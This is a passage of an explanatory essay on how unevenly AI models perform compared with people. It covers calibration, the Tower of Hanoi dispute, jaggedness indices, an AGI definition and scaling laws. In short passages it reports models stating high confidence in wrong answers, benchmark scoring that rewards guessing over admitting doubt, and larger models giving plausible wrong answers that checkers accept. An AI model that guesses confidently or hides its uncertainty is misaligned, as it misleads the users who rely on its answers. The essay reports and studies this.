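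An automatic test could have caught the error. METR scores its tasks automatically, but it found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that models' horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, are far shorter on real work inside these companies than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from extrapolating METR's trend.

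### Whether models know when they are wrong

A model that could identify its doubtful steps could check only those. Suppose it gets 1% of steps wrong on average in a 100-step task, and 90% of its errors fall among the five steps it is least sure of. Checking and repairing those five would raise its chance of finishing the task without an error from 37% to about 90%.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. But calibration alone is not enough to find errors. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check.

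Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, must state their confidence in each answer. The leading models of early 2025 got most of the questions wrong but were usually highly confident. These questions are hard for nearly everyone, though, so the results are weak evidence about models' confidence on easy ones.

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and models to estimate their own performance before and after each of several tasks. Both were overconfident beforehand. People who had done badly usually lowered their estimates afterwards, but the models often did not. When asked to identify hand-drawn sketches, Gemini got almost none right, then estimated that it had got most of them right.

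The evidence from 2026 is less direct. GPT-5.5 in the calculator tests and the small 15-puzzle model both gave little warning of their errors. In November, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. These tasks measure how well models judge quality rather than how confident they are, but a model that can't tell good work from bad will have trouble reviewing its own work.

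### Why training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models make confident errors because of how developers train and grade them. Some errors begin in the first stage of training, with rare facts such as a person's birthday, which a model can't predict from other people's birthdays.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so it earns 1/365 of a point on average. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to train the model to guess when it doesn't know.

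Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the confidence *t* that an answer requires, then subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its average score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 50% sure loses one point on average.

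The argument explains well why models answer when they should decline. OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one got slightly more answers right, so it would rank first on accuracy alone, but because it almost never declined, it also gave far more wrong answers. The argument applies less directly to the chess app, where the model could have found out by running a check. In that case, a better reward would favor checking as well as admitting doubt.

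### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length without changing the method.

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used this and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* to test models that reason before they answer. The models had to write out every move. They usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate soon fell to zero with more disks. Giving them the solution method did not help much. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had room for more. The Apple researchers saw this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the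 models' reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named the model Claude Opus as co-author. He argued that the models had reached their output limits. If one move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 15 disks takes some 330,000, far more than the models could write in a single answer. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could write one.

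He also found a mistake in another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the Apple researchers counted every answer as a failure.

Lawsen was right about the river puzzle, but the output limit explains only part of the Hanoi result. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, which is well under the limit, yet models were already failing at that size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested whether output length was the cause by splitting the Hanoi puzzle into shorter parts for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. It solved solvable river puzzles with more than a hundred pairs.

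In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported a complete solution for 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, with all 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves correct. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and asked it for only one move at a time. Each request contained the method, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software included in the next request.

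For each move, the software collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and its wrong answers all agree, the right answer wins a vote with a lead of *k* with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

The table shows what this means for a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, close to the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured.

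| Disks | Moves | All moves right, no voting | All moves right, lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0% | 99.9% |

Voting works this well only if the model rarely repeats the same error. In a trial that ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, the error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten once an answer exceeded roughly 700 tokens. The software therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers and asked again, which did not require the model to detect its own errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

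The run also helps to explain Apple's result. Meyerson and colleagues found that single moves did not become harder as they added disks. By *p*ⁿ, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time should solve eight disks 77% of the time, but Apple's models almost always failed at that size. The comparison is rough because Apple tested different models, but it suggests that models make each move less accurately when they write a long solution in one go, perhaps because earlier moves and mistakes crowd the context window.

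Apple's researchers therefore showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a simple procedure over a few hundred steps, even when given the method. They did not show that the models couldn't reason, and they did not test how well people do at writing out hundreds of moves without a board to look at. Lawsen showed that some of the failures came from the test itself, and that a model can correctly describe a procedure it can't carry out at length.

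Meyerson and colleagues showed that a system can correct a model's errors well enough to complete a million steps. But people had supplied the method, divided the work into single moves and decided what the software should pass from one step to the next. The puzzle also has exactly one right move at each point, so correct answers match and votes are easy to count. If the task were writing a paragraph, good answers would rarely match. Working one step at a time can also make recovery harder. *LEAD* (2026), which tests the same approach on Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with jumping checkers, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck". Each request contains only the current position, so if a wrong move wins the vote, the model has no record that would reveal the mistake.

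## Measuring a machine's unevenness against people

The tests described so far compare models with people on one kind of task at a time. To judge how uneven a model is overall, researchers have to compare its scores across very different tasks. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern across many sets of tests and many populations. They summarise it as a general factor, *g*, which is a sum of the test scores, weighted to capture as much of the variation between people as possible. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of that variation.

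A simple case shows how strong the correlations must be. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the factor's share of the variation is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

Ten tests that correlate at 0.4 give 46%. This still leaves a lot of room for uneven people. At that correlation, people who score two standard deviations above average on one test, which puts them in about the top 2%, score on average only 0.8 standard deviations above average on another. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.)

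Psychologists disagree about what *g* is. Some think a single ability, or a property of the brain such as its speed, causes people to do well on all the tests. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many separate processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. In that case *g* summarises performance without causing it. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* treats the cause as unknown, though it also reports that two different sets of tests rank people in much the same order.

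### One factor in models

Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single weighted sum of scores captures about half the variation between models, which is close to the figure for people.

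The same analysis found a second, much weaker pattern, barely distinguishable from noise. Some models did better on long tasks with tools than their general level would predict, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern is called "Claudiness" because the five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude.

Epoch AI uses this pattern to compare two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's concentration on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

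Age also inflates the correlations. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size, because both increase with age. Likewise, a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. Krakauer therefore looked at models from shorter periods. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be chance, though it could also mean that models had begun to specialise.

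### Why one factor leaves room for large gaps

The following scores are invented.

| | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Average person | 40 | 90 |

Among the three models, the two scores correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variation. Yet Model C is far better than people at mathematics and far worse at reading clocks. A correlation measures only whether scores rise and fall together, not how high they are. So a strong general factor shows that a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at most others, but it doesn't show that any model's abilities are as balanced as a person's.

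This causes a practical problem when researchers try to put people and models on one scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives an example. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, skilled people from outside the field scored 22%, slightly below random guessing, while the best model scored 94.6%. On some visual and abstract puzzles, people do very well and many models do badly. A single scale cannot rank the science questions as harder than the puzzles for people but easier for models.

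The researchers therefore estimated four abilities instead of one. By August 2026, models had passed every group of people in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On abstract puzzles, the best models ranked above the average person but below experts in six of the ten runs of the analysis, and below the average person in the other four. These estimates are uncertain because only 6% of the table of scores behind them is filled in. To get consistent answers, the researchers also had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts at every ability, which may make people's abilities look more even than they are.

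### A jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a number for unevenness itself. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, start by converting a model's score *x* on each task into a z-score:

*z* = (*x* − human average) / human standard deviation

A *z* of 2 means that the model is two human standard deviations above the human average. Models can be so far above people on some tasks that one result would swamp the rest, so the method clips the z-scores. For example, with a limit of 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across *N* tasks:

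*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ(*z*ᵢ − average *z*)² ]

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a *J* of zero. The worked example uses two of Google's models and two benchmarks, the AIME (a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high-school students) and ARC-AGI-1 (the set of coloured-grid puzzles).

| | People: average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
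| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, *z* = 1.99 | 14.25, *z* = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8%) | 41%, *z* = −1.02 | 75%, *z* = 0.47 |
| Average *z* | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| *J* | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the z-scores, so for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tasks, but more on the puzzles, so its *J* is lower.

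Two tasks are too few to establish how uneven a model is, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. The figures also depend heavily on who provides the human baseline. The AIME average comes from students who had qualified for the contest, while the puzzle average comes from a more ordinary group. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME, so with them as the baseline, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and *J* would rise to 2.01 and 1.26. The puzzle baseline is also uncertain, because the four-axis analysis describes most people as nearly perfect on such puzzles. By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro's 75% would be below the human average.

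The tests' ceilings can also make a model look uneven when it has made no mistakes. A model that answered everything correctly would get a *z* of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, so its *J* would be 0.47. Clipping can hide unevenness. If a model is 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 40 on another, both scores count as 3 and *J* is zero.

Clipping is most damaging for elementary errors, because people score high and vary little on easy tasks. If they average 98% with a standard deviation of 2%, a model that scores 80% is nine standard deviations below the average and a model that scores 10% is 44 below. Clipping sets both to −3. The index also gives little weight to isolated failures. A model with a *z* of 1 on 99 tasks and −3 on the hundredth would have a *J* of only 0.40.

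People are uneven too, so a machine's *J* should be compared with a realistic human value rather than with zero. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this unevenness and use averages over many people because of it. The correlations behind *g* can be used to estimate how uneven individuals are. If two tests correlate at 0.4 and scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in ten would have a *J* of 0.91 or more, and about one in 170 would have 1.50 or more. By this rough estimate, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more uneven than nearly anyone on these two tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro was within the ordinary human range.

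### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses human psychology more directly. It counts an AI as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing correlations among many mental tests. The theory puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow skills below those. The definition has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points.

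| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The models scored zero for storing memories on tests such as recalling the plot of a film the user showed them the previous weekend, or applying a formatting rule the user explained earlier in the week. On speed, both models got full marks for reading, writing and simple calculation. The overall speed score is low because the test also includes reacting to images and sounds and moving a pointer, where GPT-5 was slow.

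Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists scores for only these two models, so 57% does not measure the models of autumn 2026. The score for on-the-spot reasoning may be especially out of date, because that ability includes working out rules from feedback, which GPT-6 Astra did very well in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The equal weights are the easiest part to criticise. GPT-5 got 29 of 30 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, but 28 of 70 for everything else. Its score would be 68% if those three abilities carried half the total weight instead of 30%, and 46% if they carried a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favour breadth and that other choices could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that psychological theory determines the list of abilities, but not how to weight them, how to combine them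 or what help a model may have with memory.

Whether a model is allowed outside help matters most where it scores zero. A model whose harness keeps searchable notes might recall the film's plot a week later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another, and they doubt that long contexts can substitute for memory over days or weeks. But a user who only wants the plot may not care whether it comes from the model itself or from its notes.

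Adding the scores is a more serious problem than weighting them, because strengths in some areas can make up for any weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a model could score 90% while being unable to store a single memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. A score of 100% is also a demanding standard for people, because it requires mastery of all ten areas, and many well-educated adults would fall short.

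### Why users meet more failures than an average suggests

Even a fair average can mislead someone deciding whether to rely on a model. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to explain why. The pylons are tasks the model can do correctly, and the planks between them are tasks where it has to estimate from what it knows nearby. Longer spans sag more, which makes them more dangerous.

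Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone crossing spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A person who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres on average would trust the engineer's figure and be wrong to do so. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In the full model, Gans places the pylons at random along a line of tasks and lets the correct answer vary unpredictably between them. If a task lies at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *L*, the expected squared error is

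*d*(*L* − *d*) / *L*

This is zero at a pylon and largest in the middle of the gap, and it averages *L*/6 over the gap. If pylons are placed randomly, the gap around a random task is on average twice as long as the average gap, so the expected error is twice what it would be if every gap had the average length.

A user who could see the pylons would be much better off, because they could use the model on short spans and do the other tasks themselves. Gans calls this calibration, and it can make a model worth using even when relying on it for everything would be a mistake. Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones would still make up 80% of the distance.

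The paradox depends on the engineer counting each span once. A benchmark that sampled each kind of task as often as a user meets it would give the right average. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a later version of the paper, states more generally that an organisation does worse than the benchmark predicts exactly when it most often uses the model for the tasks the model handles worst. Suppose a model gets 99% of routine questions and 60% of unusual ones right. It will score 95% on a benchmark with one unusual question in ten, but only 80% at a company where half the questions are unusual. At a company with only routine questions it will score 99%, so the benchmark can also be too pessimistic. Gans's analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how often either case occurs, but it is a good reason to publish results by type of task.

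### Errors that people make

A comparison with people can also be unfair to machines, because people make elementary errors too. In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people, including students at leading universities, say the ball costs ten cents. The correct answer is five cents, because if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

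This mistake looks a lot like the car-wash error. The problem contains numbers that suggest a quick answer, and people give that answer without checking it against the condition. If saying "walk" proved that a machine cannot reason, this mistake would prove the same of those students.

Too many adults make the bat-and-ball mistake for it to count as an elementary error as defined here. The definition is biased in people's favor because it covers only tasks that they nearly always get right. Someone could equally collect tasks that every pocket calculator gets right, such as computing 378 × 64 in under a second, and conclude that people are deficient. Elementary errors show that a model's abilities differ from a person's, but they don't by themselves show that the model is less capable overall.

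### What a test can reveal about an ability

*Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, applies psychology's old distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people and machines. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. For example, a child who can't yet pronounce a word may still understand it. Firestone argued that a fair comparison should place similar constraints on people and machines, or adapt the test so that each can show the same ability.

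An earlier experiment by Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone shows why people and machines should be compared under the same constraints. Image-recognition programs confidently label some images as familiar objects when people see only meaningless patterns. But the programs had to choose a label from a fixed list, while people were free to call the image meaningless, so the difference doesn't by itself show that the programs see in a completely alien way. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen, they did far better than chance.

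Several results on language models fit this argument. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when the software stopped discarding its reasoning, so the lower score had partly measured the software. The distinction also applies to successes, since a program that replays recorded human moves gets a perfect score on those games but cannot learn anything. Competence is of limited value if a model rarely uses it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently knew that a car has to be at the car wash, but a user who received only its first answer would still have walked there.

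Memory aids can affect how models compare with people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) had models and 11 people play a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes without searching the same box needlessly. The models always had a record of their earlier moves. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 without such a record and 0.98 with it. Comparing the models with people who had no record would therefore slightly overstate the models' relative performance.

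The same applies to calculators and search engines. The jaggedness index compares a model without tools to people without tools, which is reasonable for studying the model itself. A company choosing between an employee and an AI system should let both use software. Comparing a person who has a spreadsheet with a model that has none, or the reverse, is useful for neither purpose. Human baselines can also be weak for simpler reasons. ActiveVision's sample was three people, and CORE-100's raters helped choose its questions.

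### Different errors, and harder to anticipate

Even under equal conditions, a person and a machine with the same error rate can make very different errors. In the box game, Haznitrama and colleagues found that people mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked. Several models had the whole record and still scored near zero on the hardest version with images. A supervisor who knew only about human errors would have offered them notes, which they already had. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the images, though the text only repeated what the images showed.

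Because of the correlations behind *g*, people are used to judging someone's abilities from a few tasks. With models, the same habit can lead users to trust a system on easy tasks because it did well on hard ones, a danger Morris and colleagues also point out. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) quotes the researcher Olawale Salaudeen, who thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that the traits behind a model's behaviour are very different from human ones. If so, a test that measures reasoning in people may measure something else in a model.

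Unpredictable errors are also harder to catch. Suppose an employee gets 2% of entries wrong, and a reviewer who knows the usual slips catches nine in ten of them, leaving errors in 0.2% of entries. If a model gets only 1% wrong, but in unexpected places where the reviewer catches half, errors remain in 0.5% of entries, more than twice as many.

This disadvantage need not be permanent, since some model errors follow known patterns. Users can learn to look for an unstated condition or an irrelevant number, as teachers learn to expect the answer "ten cents". But other failures vary from run to run. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy version of the box game with images, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs. What users learn about one model also may not apply to its successor.

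## What more computing power and data have changed

Developers have usually given newer models more computing power than older ones. They can use it to train a larger network on more text, to extend the reinforcement learning that follows, or to let the finished model compute for longer before it answers. These uses have had different effects on elementary errors, so a claim that "scale" fixed a problem, or failed to, means little unless the reader knows which of the three changed.

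### A formula for the gains from more text

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how much a larger training run on text should help. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), they trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion weights and recorded each one's loss, which is the average penalty of −log *p* per token. They then fitted a formula:

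*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be sure which word comes next in most sentences. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training text. *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

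The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the formula's results for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times the weights and data. Training computation grows with *N* × *D*, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much.

| Part of the loss | Chinchilla | Ten times the weights and data |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable (*E*) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
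| From limited size | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| From limited data | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 |

The part of the loss that training can reduce falls by half, from about 0.25 to 0.12, but the total loss falls by only 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81. This raises the typical probability given to the token that actually comes next from e^(−1.94), or 14%, to 16%.

These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and found that the formula fitted it poorly. The original team's software had stopped searching for the best constants too early, and rounding them for publication made the fit worse. With the corrected constants, *E* is 1.82 and the reducible part in the example is 0.07 rather than 0.16. The hundredfold run still removes about half of it.

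Even the corrected formula is only a rough guide to very large runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further they were extrapolated from small runs to large ones. Lowering the loss is also not always the developer's main aim. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per weight, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers often train small models on far more than that, because small models are cheaper to run.

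### How a simple error survives a lower loss

The loss is an average over every token in a huge amount of text, so a rare error hardly affects it. Suppose an error affects one token in a million, and correcting it would raise the probability of the right token from 1% to 99%. The penalty at that token would fall from 4.61 to 0.01, but the average would fall by only 0.0000046. The hundredfold training run lowers the average by more than 25,000 times as much, so nearly all of its predicted improvement could occur without correcting the error.

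Larger training runs correct many rare errors, because much of what a good model still has to learn is rare. But training prioritizes errors that are common in text and make predictions much worse, which are not necessarily the errors people find elementary. People also rarely write down what everyone knows, such as that a car must be present to be washed.

### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far, and attributed its improvement mainly to more training on text. In the company's own tests, it answered factual questions more accurately than GPT-4o and made up fewer answers, as expected of a model that can store more facts. But it did much worse at competition mathematics than o3-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's size or the amount of training text, so outsiders cannot compare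 the result with the formula.

Reasoning models raised the scores on Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, where more text had helped little. They combine more reinforcement learning with more computation per answer. One way to isolate the effect of computation per answer is to run the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, as Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*. They asked for as many ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature, and stopped when an idea repeated an earlier one or made little sense. The model averaged about 18 ideas per question without extended reasoning and 31 to 35 with it. More reasoning did not always help, since OpenAI's o3 averaged about 25 at low, medium and high effort.

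The count is weak evidence of the ideas' quality, because another model judged only whether they were new and coherent. It does show that improvement can be uneven. The stronger models produced many ideas for some questions and very few for others, and much of the rise in their averages came from the questions that drew exceptionally many ideas.

### Better on hard questions, still unsafe on easy ones

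*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) is the best-known study of whether scale removes easy errors. It covered 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. The models had to add numbers, unscramble words, find cities, answer science questions and rearrange information. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and used people's expectations to rate its difficulty from 0 to 100, where 100 means that everyone would fail.

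They also sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, the last covering refusals and any text that didn't answer the question. Larger models, and models with further training to follow instructions, gave more correct answers, and they did better on questions that people found easier. But in nearly every case, no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to rely on the answers. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

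Models also became less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, which people checking the answers often accepted. This is the main reason the paper's title includes "less reliable", since accuracy had gone up. The change is less alarming than it sounds, because the early models often "avoided" a question only by producing irrelevant text. The later models declined for better reasons, but not often enough to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

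Wrong answers to many of the study's easy questions also don't meet the definition of elementary error. Participants expected about 18% of people to fail at turning "efe" into a word. The results show that the models had no range of easy questions they could answer reliably, but they don't show how often the models failed at tasks that nearly everyone gets right. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use tools or reason at length, so the study describes an earlier generation of models.

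### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models seem better at declining to answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four fairly small models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions that left out necessary information. The models scored 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1, mostly by correctly declining. They did much worse on questions with an impossible premise, as larger models did on SaliTrap, the benchmark of impossible tasks.

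Errors on easy questions have lasted longer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested models on well-known puzzles rewritten to be trivial. A river-crossing puzzle, for instance, becomes trivial if the boat has room for everyone. Models that solved the originals tended to fail on the trivial versions, with errors that suggested they had memorised the originals. These failures are stronger evidence than a low score on unfamiliar questions, because the models had already solved harder puzzles.

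Reasoning may even widen the difference between what people and models find hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that the more a model reasoned, the less its difficulties matched people's. The small model GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer chains of thought for problems that people found harder, even where its success rate did not track human difficulty. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which compares models' performance with the error rates of a nationwide group of exam candidates, extra computation helped models solve many of the hardest problems but led to overthinking on others.

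Small changes in wording matter less than they did, at least for the strongest models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested requests that limited the number of words in an answer. GPT-5 met the limit in 96% of the standard requests, and in 88% of cases it met the limit in all ten versions of a request. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83% and 40%. If GPT-5's failures had been independent of one another, it would have got all ten versions right only 0.96¹⁰ = 66% of the time. Its failures therefore seem to be concentrated in certain requests, which makes them easier to find than random slips.

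In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months as agents that carry out tasks with tools. They measured whether an agent gets the same result each time, still works when instructions are reworded or tools malfunction, and can predict when it is likely to fail. Over that period, accuracy rose considerably, but reliability by these measures rose only a little.

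One of the measures makes progress look slower than it is. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that always fails scores 1 for consistency, the same as one that always succeeds. If it improves from never succeeding to succeeding four times in five, its score drops from 1 to 0.36, although it has become far more useful. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate reliability from accuracy. But some of the slow progress may have occurred because agents now sometimes complete tasks they used to fail every time.

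### When larger models do worse

On a few tasks, accuracy falls as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. In 2023, Ian McKenzie and colleagues published a collection of such tasks, gathered through a public contest. One task asks whether a bet was a good decision. Suppose someone pays $10 for a 90% chance of winning $100 and loses. The bet was still good, because its average profit was $80. But in every example in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, and larger models were more likely to pick up the misleading rule that a bet is good if it wins.

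*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) cites work by Jason Wei and colleagues, who found that accuracy on many such tasks fell at first as models grew, then rose again in still larger models. A drop in accuracy between two model sizes is therefore weak evidence of how the next size will perform.

Researchers continue to find problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, though these are a minority. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems on which small open models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. These made up 3.9% to 11.3% of the benchmarks they came from. The researchers selected the problems because small models did better on them, so the selection accounts for part of the gap.

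*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found 375 cases in which a smaller vision model beat a larger one on some type of question, then retested both models with written steps. The smaller model's typical advantage disappeared, though it still led in 96 of the cases, while the larger model led in 101. Some of this change would probably have happened without written steps, since a lead that arose by chance tends to shrink in a second test, but the 96 remaining cases are harder to attribute to chance. Both studies cover only open models, and there is no comparable test of the largest commercial ones. The car-wash question hints at something similar, since the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did better on it than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

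Whether scale helps can also depend on how testers score the results. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, more capable models made better forecasts by a measure for yes-or-no questions, but did worse when scored on the full range of values they considered possible, because they committed too strongly to one outcome. This problem persisted in frontier models.

### Overthinking an apple and an orange

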